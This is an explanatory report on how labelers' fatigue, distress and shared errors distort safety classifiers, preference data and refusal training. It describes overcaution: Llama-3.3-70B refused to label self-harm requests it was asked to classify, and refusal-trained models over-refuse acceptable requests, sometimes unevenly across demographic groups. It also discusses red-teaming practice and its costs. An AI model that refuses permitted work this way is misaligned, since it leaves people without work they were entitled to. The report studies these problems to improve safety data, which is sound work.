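*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) gives evidence that classifiers learn patterns of this kind from labelers. In one of its studies, labelers were more likely to mark a post as hate speech if it mentioned a group stereotyped as incompetent. The classifiers made errors in line with labelers' stereotypes. That bias came from a social belief, but a classifier has no access to the reason for a label, so a bias caused by exhaustion should carry over in the same way.

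### Majority votes and shared errors

Developers often collect three labels for each item and keep the majority. If three labelers each miss 20% of harmful items and their errors are independent, a majority misses an item only when at least two of them do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

After the threshold shift, a majority vote of three labelers who err independently cuts false alarms from 2% to 0.1% and lowers the classifier's cutoff from 0.62 to 0.56. If the three always miss the same items, the vote still misses 20% of harmful content and the cutoff stays at 0.62.

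A majority vote can leave the miss rate almost unchanged even when labelers don't copy each other. Suppose that 75 of every 100 harmful items are obvious and 25 are veiled, and that each of three labelers misses one in 30 of the obvious items and 70% of the veiled ones. Each labeler then misses 20% of all the items. The majority misses almost none of the obvious items but 78% of the veiled ones, which is 19.8% overall. For any item that most labelers miss, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single label.

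A developer could instead count an item as harmful if any one of the three labelers flags it. In this example, that rule cuts the miss rate to 8.6%, but if each labeler wrongly flags 2% of acceptable items, the rule wrongly flags 5.9% of them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, used a similar rule for the Civil Comments dataset of online comments, counting a comment as toxic if 30% of its raters had said so and as a threat if 10% had.

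Shared errors are probably more common when few people can do the work. If the same three Hausa speakers label everything and all three are exhausted, for example, no one else can outvote them. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined 25 language portions of these datasets and found that those in languages with fewer resources were thinner and less verified. In one pipeline, the Swahili data met the paper's standard but the Hausa data did not, which the paper attributes to too little checking by native speakers.

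### Test sets with the same errors

A test set can't reveal the errors a classifier learned from its training labels if the test labels contain the same errors. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 items in a test set are harmful, but labelers marked 20 of those as acceptable because they were a kind of veiled insult that labelers also approved in the training set. All the other labels are right. Classifier A has learned to approve these insults and makes no other mistakes, while classifier B classifies every item correctly. Measured against the test labels, A gets a perfect score and B appears to make 20 errors.

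| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items really missed | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy on the test labels | 100% | 98% |
| Apparent false alarms | 0 | 20 |
| True accuracy | 98% | 100% |

A company that relied on these results would release classifier A, which misses a fifth of harmful items, and might report that A makes no mistakes.

If the labelers had instead made scattered errors in the test set, both classifiers would have looked worse than they were, and B would probably still have scored higher. A company whose classifier scores 96% on a test set can't tell from that number alone whether the labeling errors are scattered or systematic.

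*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio, and warns that label errors in them could mislead people about which model performs best. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) considers errors in test labels at least as harmful as errors in training labels, although most methods for finding errors cover only training data. As with gold items, the safest remedy is to have people from outside the queue label the test set.

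### Audits of safety datasets

Zhu and colleagues did an early audit of data for training harmless language models. They built 11 datasets from public sources, seven of them from Civil Comments, and checked the labels automatically. Their method turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the texts closest to it, and assumes that close neighbors share the same true label. It estimates how often labelers erred from how much neighbors' labels agree, then flags the labels that conflict most with those of their neighbors.

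The method found errors in 6.16% of labels on average, ranging from about 2% to 15%, though people did not check all of these. A method that compares neighbors would also overlook shared errors, because a wrongly approved insult looks correct when similar insults were also approved.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated how often labelers marked harmful content as safe and safe content as harmful. The cutoffs in the table come from putting these estimates into the formula.

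| Dataset | Harmful items labeled safe | Safe items labeled harmful | True probability at a cutoff of 0.5 | Labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 11.1% | 15.4% | 0.47 | 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 10.7% | 12.5% | 0.49 | 4.5% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 18.7% | 17.4% | 0.51 | 12.4% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 50.2% | 49.8% | None | 15.1% |

In the first three datasets the two kinds of error are about equally common, so the cutoff hardly moves. These averages show no sign of the raised threshold that desensitization or fatigue might cause, but they could hide one for particular kinds of item.

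The result in the last row is mostly an artifact of how the data was labeled. In the original Harmless dataset, people chose the less harmful of two conversations. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labeled the chosen conversation harmless and the other harmful, even if both were terrible. The two error rates add up to 1, so the learned probability no longer depends on η, and a classifier trained on these labels was right 49.7% of the time.

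The estimates for Civil Comments are less believable. They imply that labelers marked about 30% of non-toxic comments as toxic. At least 30% of all comments would then have a toxic label, but Zhu and colleagues report about ten harmless comments for every harmful one.

Correcting the labels improved the classifiers, though most of the measured gain on BeaverTails came from changing the test labels. A classifier trained on the original labels matched 88.4% of the original test labels, and one trained on corrected labels matched 92.1% of the corrected test labels. On test items where the original and corrected labels agreed, the two classifiers scored 91.6% and 92.1%. Rare categories improved more. For threats in Civil Comments, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 37.6 to 51.0 on the items where the labels agreed.

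The team also had people relabel disputed items in a sample of 2,000 comments. On this sample, the F1 score for toxicity rose from 47.3 to 53.9 for one model and from 41.3 to 55.2 for another. This comparison is the most convincing because people, not the algorithm, settled the disputed labels. But the algorithm had picked half of the sample as likely errors, so the gain on ordinary comments would be smaller.

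More recent audits give very different error rates. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models argue over whether an answer breaks a written policy. Its audit reversed 14.7% of labels in a sample of 150 BeaverTails items and 14.4% in a sample of 270 from ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with AI systems. The audit checked only items that the system had judged to be violations, so it could find items wrongly labeled safe but few wrongly labeled harmful. Some labels may also have been reversed because the audit applied a different policy from the original labelers.

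*ATBench* (2026) reports far fewer errors. Five graduate students from the research team reviewed 1,000 records of AI agents' actions and reversed the safe or unsafe verdict on only five. They also made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk. An automated pipeline had produced and filtered the original labels, so the low rate is weak evidence of how often human labelers make mistakes. The students also judged whether each record supported its existing label, which may have inclined them to accept it.

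An audit needs to use the dataset's own policy to count errors fairly. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which compares moderation models on seven benchmarks, keeps each benchmark's definition of unsafe content because the definitions differ. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) instead relabeled existing safety datasets in two phases, with people settling the difficult cases. Neither a shared policy nor a second round of labels shows why the first labelers made their mistakes.

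### Experiments that add errors on purpose

Researchers can find out what a given amount of label noise does to a classifier by starting with labels they trust and corrupting them. Audits can't show this, because nobody knows all the true labels.

*Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing* (2022) trained classifiers on posts from separate social media servers, using toxicity labels from Perspective, an automatic scoring tool, and then simulated labelers' mistakes. The classifiers got worse gradually as the share of wrong labels rose. Classifiers trained instead on the content warnings that users put on their own posts performed poorly. These warnings had almost no agreement with Perspective's labels (κ = 0.01), which the paper attributes to users' differing ideas of what is sensitive. Labels that followed one consistent standard, even with some mistakes, were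 therefore much more useful for training than labels based on many personal standards.

*An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) used noisy labels from "synthetic raters", models that the researchers had trained to label comments. A model tends to make the same mistake on similar comments, so its errors should resemble those of labelers who share a blind spot more closely than random label flips would. The noisy labels agreed with the clean ones 95% of the time. Additional training on clean labels improved the classifier's AUC by 0.6% over the simplest method. When the raters agreed with the clean labels 95.5% of the time, the gain shrank to 0.1%. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

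These gains are small, but AUC measures only ranking, and class-dependent noise preserves the ranking. AUC could stay the same even if a shift in the cutoff doubled the amount of harmful content a classifier missed on a platform.

### No classifier error traced to distress or fatigue

No published study seems to have measured labelers' distress or fatigue, scored the accuracy of their labels, and tested how the errors affected a classifier. The closest evidence comes from two papers that analyzed the same set of tweets.

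In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) had 908 people label batches of up to 50 tweets. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive language. They suggest that fatigue or boredom may be the cause. However, the tweets in each batch were randomly ordered once and shown to everyone in that order, so the team couldn't separate fatigue from the effect of earlier tweets. The decline was also significant in only five of ten combinations of task version and label. Because the tweets have no reference labels, the study couldn't measure whether later labels were less accurate.

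The effect on a classifier would probably be small. About 30% of the labels were hate speech, so a fall of 2.8 percentage points removes roughly one in eleven of them by the end of a batch. If every lost label was a miss and the early labels were perfect, the average miss rate for the batch would be about 4.5%, and the classifier's effective cutoff would rise from 0.5 to about 0.52. Training only on the last tweets in each batch would raise it to about 0.55. The effect could be larger over a work shift of 1,500 items, or the decline could stop after the first 50.

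The other paper, *Annotation Sensitivity*, did train classifiers on these labels. The team trained BERT, a small language model, ten times on the labels from each of the five versions of the task and tested it on the labels from every version. The classifiers agreed less with offensive language labels when people had first judged all the tweets for hate speech than when they had labeled offensive language first. The team suspects fatigue but says it had not yet tested for it. Agreement with hate speech labels showed no similar drop when people gave those labels on a second pass, which makes fatigue a less convincing explanation.

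The difference also appeared mainly when the classifiers were tested against the second-pass labels. Classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as the others. Tired labelers may therefore have made the classifiers look worse than they were without making them much worse.

Mortágua's simulation of tired annotators measured how their errors affected a model's F1 score, but the models predicted things such as wine quality, survival on the Titanic and handwritten digits. Studies of real labelers often lack the information needed to measure this effect. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why people label offensive language differently, left out the order of the items and lists mood and brief distractions as traits that researchers may not be able to measure reliably.

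A moderation company could fill part of this gap with data it already collects. It could assign items to hours at random, train one classifier on labels from the first two hours of each shift and another on labels from the last two, then test both on labels from outside experts. A difference in their results would show that errors related to time on shift affect the classifier. To test the effect of distress, the company would also need to know how labelers felt, and the classifiers it compares should be trained on labels from people with similar experience who labeled the same kinds of items.

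### Correcting the classifier

A developer can correct for class-dependent noise without knowing its cause. The simplest correction is to lower the cutoff. A true probability of 0.5 corresponds to a learned probability of

½ × (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀)

A classifier that flags items above the shifted threshold of 0.41 makes the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels with a cutoff of 0.5. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same relation between true and learned probabilities and uses it to correct the classifier's output after training.

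The developer can estimate the two error rates from gold items. With 200 harmful and 200 acceptable gold items, the estimated cutoff is accurate to about ±0.03. But if the gold items are too easy, and labelers miss 10% of the harmful ones when their true miss rate is 20%, the developer will set the cutoff at 0.46 and correct less than half of the error.

The other common method changes the training itself. A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a penalty for predictions that don't fit the label. Let ℓ₁ be the penalty if an item is harmful and ℓ₀ the penalty if it is acceptable. The corrected penalties are

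[(1 − ρ₀)ℓ₁ − ρ₁ℓ₀] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀) for a harmful label

[(1 − ρ₁)ℓ₀ − ρ₀ℓ₁] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀) for an acceptable label

For the threshold shift, an item labeled harmful gets a penalty of 1.26ℓ₁ − 0.26ℓ₀, and one labeled acceptable gets 1.03ℓ₀ − 0.03ℓ₁. A truly harmful item gets the first penalty 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, which averages to ℓ₁, the penalty it would get if it were always labeled correctly. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) proves this for any number of categories. It also notes that the corrected loss can be negative, and suggests assuming somewhat less noise than estimated to make the correction more cautious.

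Both methods can fail when labelers mostly miss one kind of item, because the average miss rate is too low for veiled insults and too high for killings. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes a correction that uses separate error rates for each item, but a developer would have to know those rates. Estimating them for a few broad kinds of item is more practical. Labelers miss 51% of the veiled insults, with 2% false alarms, so the corrected cutoff for those insults would be about 0.26. No correction of this kind works if labelers miss every veiled insult, since the labels then contain no information about what they missed.

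In that case only new labels help, and a company that suspects fatigue might start with items from the end of each session. But relabeling all of them can make the data worse. After the threshold shift, the hypothetical labeler approves 902 of 1,000 items, 20 of which are harmful. A rested colleague who checks all 902 will find about 18 of the harmful items but wrongly flag about 44 harmless ones.

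It is better to have software choose what to relabel. A classifier trained on labels from early in the session could rank the approved items by how harmful they seem. If the top 100 contained 15 of the 20 misses, the colleague would find 13 or 14 of them and wrongly flag about four acceptable items, or somewhat more if high-scoring items are harder to judge. She would also watch fewer harmful items. A third person could then settle the disagreements.

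As with the fast answers, the company should mix in an equal share of items from early in the session for comparison, chosen in the same way.

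## What labeling errors do to refusal training

Refusal training changes a language model so that it declines harmful requests and answers acceptable ones, whereas a safety classifier checks the requests the model receives and the answers it gives from outside. Refusal training can fail through harmful compliance, when the model gives an answer that the policy forbids, or through over-refusal, when it declines a request that only sounds harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

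Developers usually train a model to refuse in two stages. The model first learns from examples that pair a request with a good response, which is a refusal if the request is harmful. Then people or other models compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

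### Where people's judgment enters

Refusal training involves at least six kinds of human judgment. The table lists the likely effect of errors in each. These effects are predictions based on how each step works, not findings.

| Judgment | Lapse | Raised threshold | Avoidance of upsetting items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this request harmful? | Quickest label, often "acceptable": harmful compliance | Borderline harmful requests get answers: harmful compliance | "Harmful" after a few words: over-refusal |
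| Writing a refusal | Stock sentence with no reason: over-refusal | Answers part of the request: harmful compliance | Short refusal without reading to the end: over-refusal |
| Which response is better? | Random choice: weaker training in both directions | Picks the more detailed harmful answer: harmful compliance | Picks the refusal because it is milder to read: over-refusal |
| Did the response break a rule? | "No": harmful compliance | Misses subtle violations: harmful compliance | Skips the item: few examples of the worst violations |
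| Writing the policy | Leaves out an exception or a banned case: either | Allows too much: harmful compliance | Leaves the worst cases vague: either |
| Checking a model's label | Accepts it: repeats the model's error | Accepts labels that miss subtle harm: harmful compliance | Accepts it without opening the item: repeats the model's error |

Labels on requests determine which responses training rewards. Suppose a nurse asks how much paracetamol is fatal, and the policy allows an answer. A labeler who finds suicide upsetting may mark the request harmful as soon as she sees the word "fatal", and training will then reward a refusal. If she skips such requests instead, the dataset will contain fewer examples about overdoses, and the model will have to rely on what it learned from other topics.

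Hurried refusals may also teach the model to refuse too much. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on refusal statements alone, on rationales (explanations of why a request is a problem) alone, or on both. The models trained only on rationales refused acceptable requests least often, whether the safety data had 256 examples or 2,048. A tired writer who pastes the same sentence under every harmful request supplies only the refusal statement. The study didn't examine tired writers, but its results suggest that collecting more of these refusals wouldn't fix the problem.

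For choices between two responses, a reward model typically assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If careful labelers prefer a refusal to a harmful answer 95% of the time, the refusal scores 2.94 higher. If they choose at random on a fifth of the pairs, the refusal wins 86% of the time and its lead falls to 1.82. The model still learns to refuse, but more weakly.

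Labelers who avoid reading upsetting content can reverse the preference. Suppose a request is acceptable but upsetting, and careful labelers prefer the refusal only 20% of the time. If labelers pick the refusal without reading the answer on 40% of these pairs, the refusal wins 52% of the time and gets the higher score. Random choices cannot reverse the preference, because they only pull the share toward 50%.

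### Rule violations and the data for a reward model

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how people's judgments shaped Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue system. The team wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Raters tried to get Sparrow to break one rule and then said whether it had. Other raters picked the best of several responses. Sparrow's reward combined a preference score with the average of its rule scores, so an error about one rule had little effect on the total, while a preference for a harmful answer counted in full.

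Raters judged violations on a five-step scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The team merged the two steps at each end and discarded every "unsure" rating. A rater who didn't want to think about an upsetting conversation could therefore remove it from the data by choosing "unsure".

To protect raters, the team also limited how often they saw certain harms. It collected 284 ratings for the rule against sexual aggression and 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings. Based on the violation rates it reports, raters found about 37 violations of the first rule and 1,760 of the second. If they had missed ten violations of each, those would be about a fifth of all cases of sexual aggression but a negligible share of the claims about feelings. Limiting exposure is good for raters, but it makes each label on the worst material more important.

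Raters took a tutorial and had to pass comprehension checks, yet they agreed on the best of three responses only 67% of the time. With so much ordinary disagreement, a drop in accuracy of a percentage point or two from fatigue would be hard to notice.

### How raters felt in two DeepMind studies

Glaese and colleagues also asked raters whether the task had affected their wellbeing more negatively than similar tasks without toxic language. An earlier DeepMind team, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), had asked the same question in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, where people judged whether a language model's continuation of a text was toxic.

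| | 2021, rating toxicity | 2022, trying to make Sparrow break rules | 2022, rating conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Contractors on Google's internal platform, paid by time | UK crowd workers | UK crowd workers |
| What the figure counts | Each person's most negative answer | Completed surveys | Raters who completed the task |
| Worse affected | 62.3% | 2.3% (12 of 533) | 6.2% (13 of 209) |

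The 2021 figure combines 30.2% who answered "much more" and 32.1% who answered "a bit more". These percentages fit a group of 53 people, 33 of whom felt worse affected.

Much of the gap may come from how the teams counted. In 2021, the survey reappeared about every two and three-quarter hours, and anyone who reported feeling worse even once counted as worse affected, even if all their other answers were neutral. If each survey had an independent 18% chance of a negative answer, 63% of people would give at least one negative answer over five surveys.

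The 2022 figure also includes people who saw nothing harmful. In pilot studies with 120 raters, 106 said they hadn't come across any harmful language. If the same share held for the 533 surveys, only about 62 would be from people who had, and 12 of 62 is 19%. The two studies could then agree almost exactly, but this is speculative because neither survey report includes the figures needed to check it.

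Working conditions differed too. In the 2021 study by Welbl and colleagues, up to 30% of the texts were toxic according to an automatic score. For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues mixed harmful rules with harmless ones and let raters skip anything without penalty. They suggest that this helped, but they didn't test it. Welbl and colleagues also let people opt out or split their time with other tasks, so the freedom to leave can't explain the whole difference.

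Skipping may change the labels even if it protects raters. Two raters said they had skipped a conversation about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable. If the most easily upset raters skip such items, the remaining labels come from less sensitive raters, who may have a higher threshold for labeling content harmful. Raters also had to read a conversation before deciding to skip it, so skipping didn't spare them the exposure.

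Neither survey report compares raters' answers with the quality of their labels. At least three people rated each text in the 2021 study, so the team could have checked whether the 16 people who answered "much more" disagreed with their colleagues more often than the other 37 did. With groups that small, the comparison would have reliably detected only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, but pooling several such studies could detect smaller ones.

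### The strain of testing AI systems

Developers also train models on the failures that red teamers provoke. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming causes a kind of strain that moderation doesn't. A moderator sees what someone else made, while a red teamer may have to speak as a white supremacist and then document the model's reply. They call this interactional labor and compare it with acting and with work in which taking part in harm leads to guilt or shame.

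People can feel distress even when they know they are interacting with a machine. Pendse and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. Participants showed bodily signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text, though less than when they could see and hear her.

There is little evidence on red teamers' mental health. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews and press reports of guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, but did not carry out a survey. They also mention that red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about the work. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes psychological research on red teamers' mental health as limited.

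Pendse and colleagues cite interviews by Zhang and colleagues, whose survey included nine red teamers. The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with harmful content, while most respondents spent 30 to 40. Among all respondents, those who worked longer without a break slept worse (r = 0.43), although the survey can't show which caused the other. Zhang and colleagues also found in the interviews that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

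Guilt gives a red teamer a reason to stop early. If she abandons a conversation just before the model gives in, the model appears to have followed its rules. Developers then have fewer failures to train on, and the model still complies with harmful requests. One red teamer liked working from a prepared list because the prompts weren't their own ideas. That may ease the guilt, but it tests only the attacks on the list.

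Another worker interviewed said that becoming hardened to harmful content can "cloud" a person's judgment. This is one worker's impression, and it doesn't indicate whether clouded judgment leads people to allow too much or too little.

### Wrong choices in a preference dataset

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched for wrong choices by raters in the 160,800 training pairs of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which many developers have used for alignment. They used a language model to measure how likely each recorded choice was, first on its own and then after the model had seen a similar pair with its label. They flagged 8,500 pairs for which this likelihood shifted unusually. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most.

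Gemini found errors in 32.4% of the flagged pairs and 14.9% of randomly chosen ones. The raters had preferred unhelpful evasions in some pairs and harmful instructions over a safe refusal in others. We would expect the second error if raters had raised their threshold for calling content harmful, but a misread policy or a careless click could also cause it. Song and colleagues mention annotator fatigue as a weakness of human relabeling, but they didn't test whether it caused any of these errors.

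The team then trained a model on the original data with DPO. After training, it ranked the chosen response above the rejected one in 71% of sampled clean pairs, but in only 41% of the pairs with confirmed errors. The model had learned from the surrounding pairs to contradict the wrong labels. It wouldn't learn to contradict a mistake that raters shared across similar pairs, and a search that compares neighbors would miss that mistake too.

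Repairing the data helped a little. The team reversed 2,890 choices and deleted 974 pairs, together 2.4% of the data. A model trained from scratch on the repaired data agreed with 68.96% of the choices in the original test set, up from 68.45%. On 142 test pairs whose recorded choice Gemini considered backwards, accuracy against the reversed labels rose from 69.0% to 70.4%. Deleting all the flagged pairs instead, apart from a few on rare topics, raised it to 72.5%, a gain of only five pairs. When the team continued training from a shared checkpoint with five random seeds, the repaired data improved accuracy on these pairs every time, by 3.6 points on average.

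These small gains don't show that label errors are harmless. If 14.9% of the unflagged pairs are also mislabeled, the repaired data still contains more than 22,000 errors. The true number could be much lower, because what counts as an error depends on the judge. Song and colleagues had Gemini and models from two other companies judge 450 flagged test pairs, and all three agreed on only 48%. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but all three models confirmed only 38.

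Song and colleagues measured how the model ranked two responses, not how often it complied with harmful requests or refused acceptable ones. They also started with noisy data and removed only some of the errors. A better estimate of the damage from each kind of error would come from an experiment that flipped a known share of clean labels, at random in one version and only for veiled or upsetting requests in another.

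Some harm may come from making raters choose between two bad responses. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) cleaned the same dataset and removed 903 of the 2,307 pairs in one harmlessness subset as toxic. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) found that training on the dataset can produce exaggerated safety behavior that differs between demographic groups, so a model may refuse acceptable questions about some groups more often than others. Both problems could occur even if the raters were rested and careful.

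### How far models have replaced human labelers

Developers can avoid many of these human errors by having a language model do the labeling. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) summarizes the main methods. In Constitutional AI, a model compares two responses under a written list of principles, and its choices replace people's harmlessness labels. In rule-based rewards, deliberative alignment and safe-completion training, a model decides whether a response satisfies a rule. Researchers got similar results when they replaced people's preferences with a model's in ordinary dialogue and summarization. These papers don't report what share of the refusal data behind current products comes from people.

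*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to judge whether a refusal was unwarranted. If one model labels the training data and a similar one grades the outcome, both may miss the same errors, as human labelers and auditors can.

Model labelers don't get tired or upset, but they may favor longer answers, their own outputs, or whichever response comes first. Lyu and Rahmani cite a study in which two judges gave consistent verdicts when asked again, with reliability above 0.95, but had a severe position bias. Asking the same judge three times and taking the majority would not remove that bias, though showing it the two responses in both orders would reveal it. In another study they cite, judges of harmfulness could perform close to chance on red-teaming material.

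### A model that avoids labeling self-harm

Lyu and Rahmani found an error that resembles avoidance when they asked Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, to classify 200 requests that six people had already labeled. The model had to identify each request's topic and other features, such as whether it asked for step-by-step instructions. For eight requests, it wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of a usable answer. All eight were among the 22 harmful requests about self-harm. The model returned usable answers for 19 acceptable requests on the same topic, which were of a kind that a model might wrongly refuse.

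A model can fail to label harmful requests without being distressed, since its own refusal training may have taught it to respond to a request instead of classifying it. The effect on a dataset would be the same as when people skip upsetting items, because some of the most dangerous requests would have no labels. The 36% failure rate for harmful requests about self-harm would be easy to miss in the overall rate of 4%. The failures didn't affect the model Lyu and Rahmani trained, because all 356 requests considered for its training data got usable answers.

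The model also saw requests for instructions where people didn't. It found them in 73 of the 182 requests that allow a comparison, including all 30 where the human reference found them. Lyu and Rahmani's system uses fixed rules to turn these answers into preferences, so the error can reverse a preference. For example, a history student might ask why a famous poisoning went undetected. The rules prefer an answer to a refusal when a sensitive topic has a historical framing, but they prefer the refusal if the model wrongly reports that the student wants step-by-step instructions. The likely result is over-refusal, although Lyu and Rahmani did not measure how often the error changed a preference.

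The labels also depend on how the model is asked. When the same model judged the responses directly instead of filling in answers for the rules, it reversed 93 of 443 preferences, or 21%. Neither version is a reliable reference, so the reversals show how unstable the labels are but not which ones are wrong.

Another model, trained on 465 of the rule-based preferences, refused 41% of 1,319 acceptable requests that resembled harmful ones and 85% of 655 toxic requests. Lyu and Rahmani do not claim that their labels improved either figure.

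### The human errors that remain

When a model does all the labeling, people still write the policy and the gold items used to test it. An error in the policy affects more labels than a human labeler's lapse does. If a tired policy writer forgets the exception for medical professionals, and 0.5% of a million requests depend on it, the model will get 5,000 labels wrong in the same direction. Human labelers might have noticed that the rule made no sense for a nurse and asked about it.

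Gold sets are small, so mistakes in them matter too. Lyu and Rahmani's six raters tied on whether a request had an educational or research purpose in 20 of 200 cases. Two of the raters had used a form with one box for this question instead of two. The 43 apparent false alarms about step-by-step instructions also depend on the human labels being right. If the raters had skimmed long requests and missed the part that asked for steps, the test would have counted the model's correct labels as errors. A developer might then rewrite the model's instructions to make it less strict, which would cause harmful compliance.

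Annotators also check labels suggested by a model. For *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), GPT-4o sorted refusals into categories and one of eight annotators verified each result. The team did this to save time, but when a checker's attention lapses, the model's label stays in place. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that annotators often adopt such suggestions. If a checker accepts 30% of the labels without reading them and catches 90% of the errors in the rest, 37% of the model's errors remain. Hiding the suggestion for a random tenth of the items would show how often the checker reaches the same answer without it.

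Automation doesn't end people's exposure to harmful content either. Software can write attacks on a model and score its responses, but *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, advises keeping people in the process and warns that testers may see disproportionate amounts of disturbing content. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), people who review the output of automated attacks face exposure similar to that of people who write the attacks. Reviewers don't have to role-play, which Pendse and colleagues consider the distinctive strain of red teaming, but they may see more harmful outputs per hour because they don't have to produce them.
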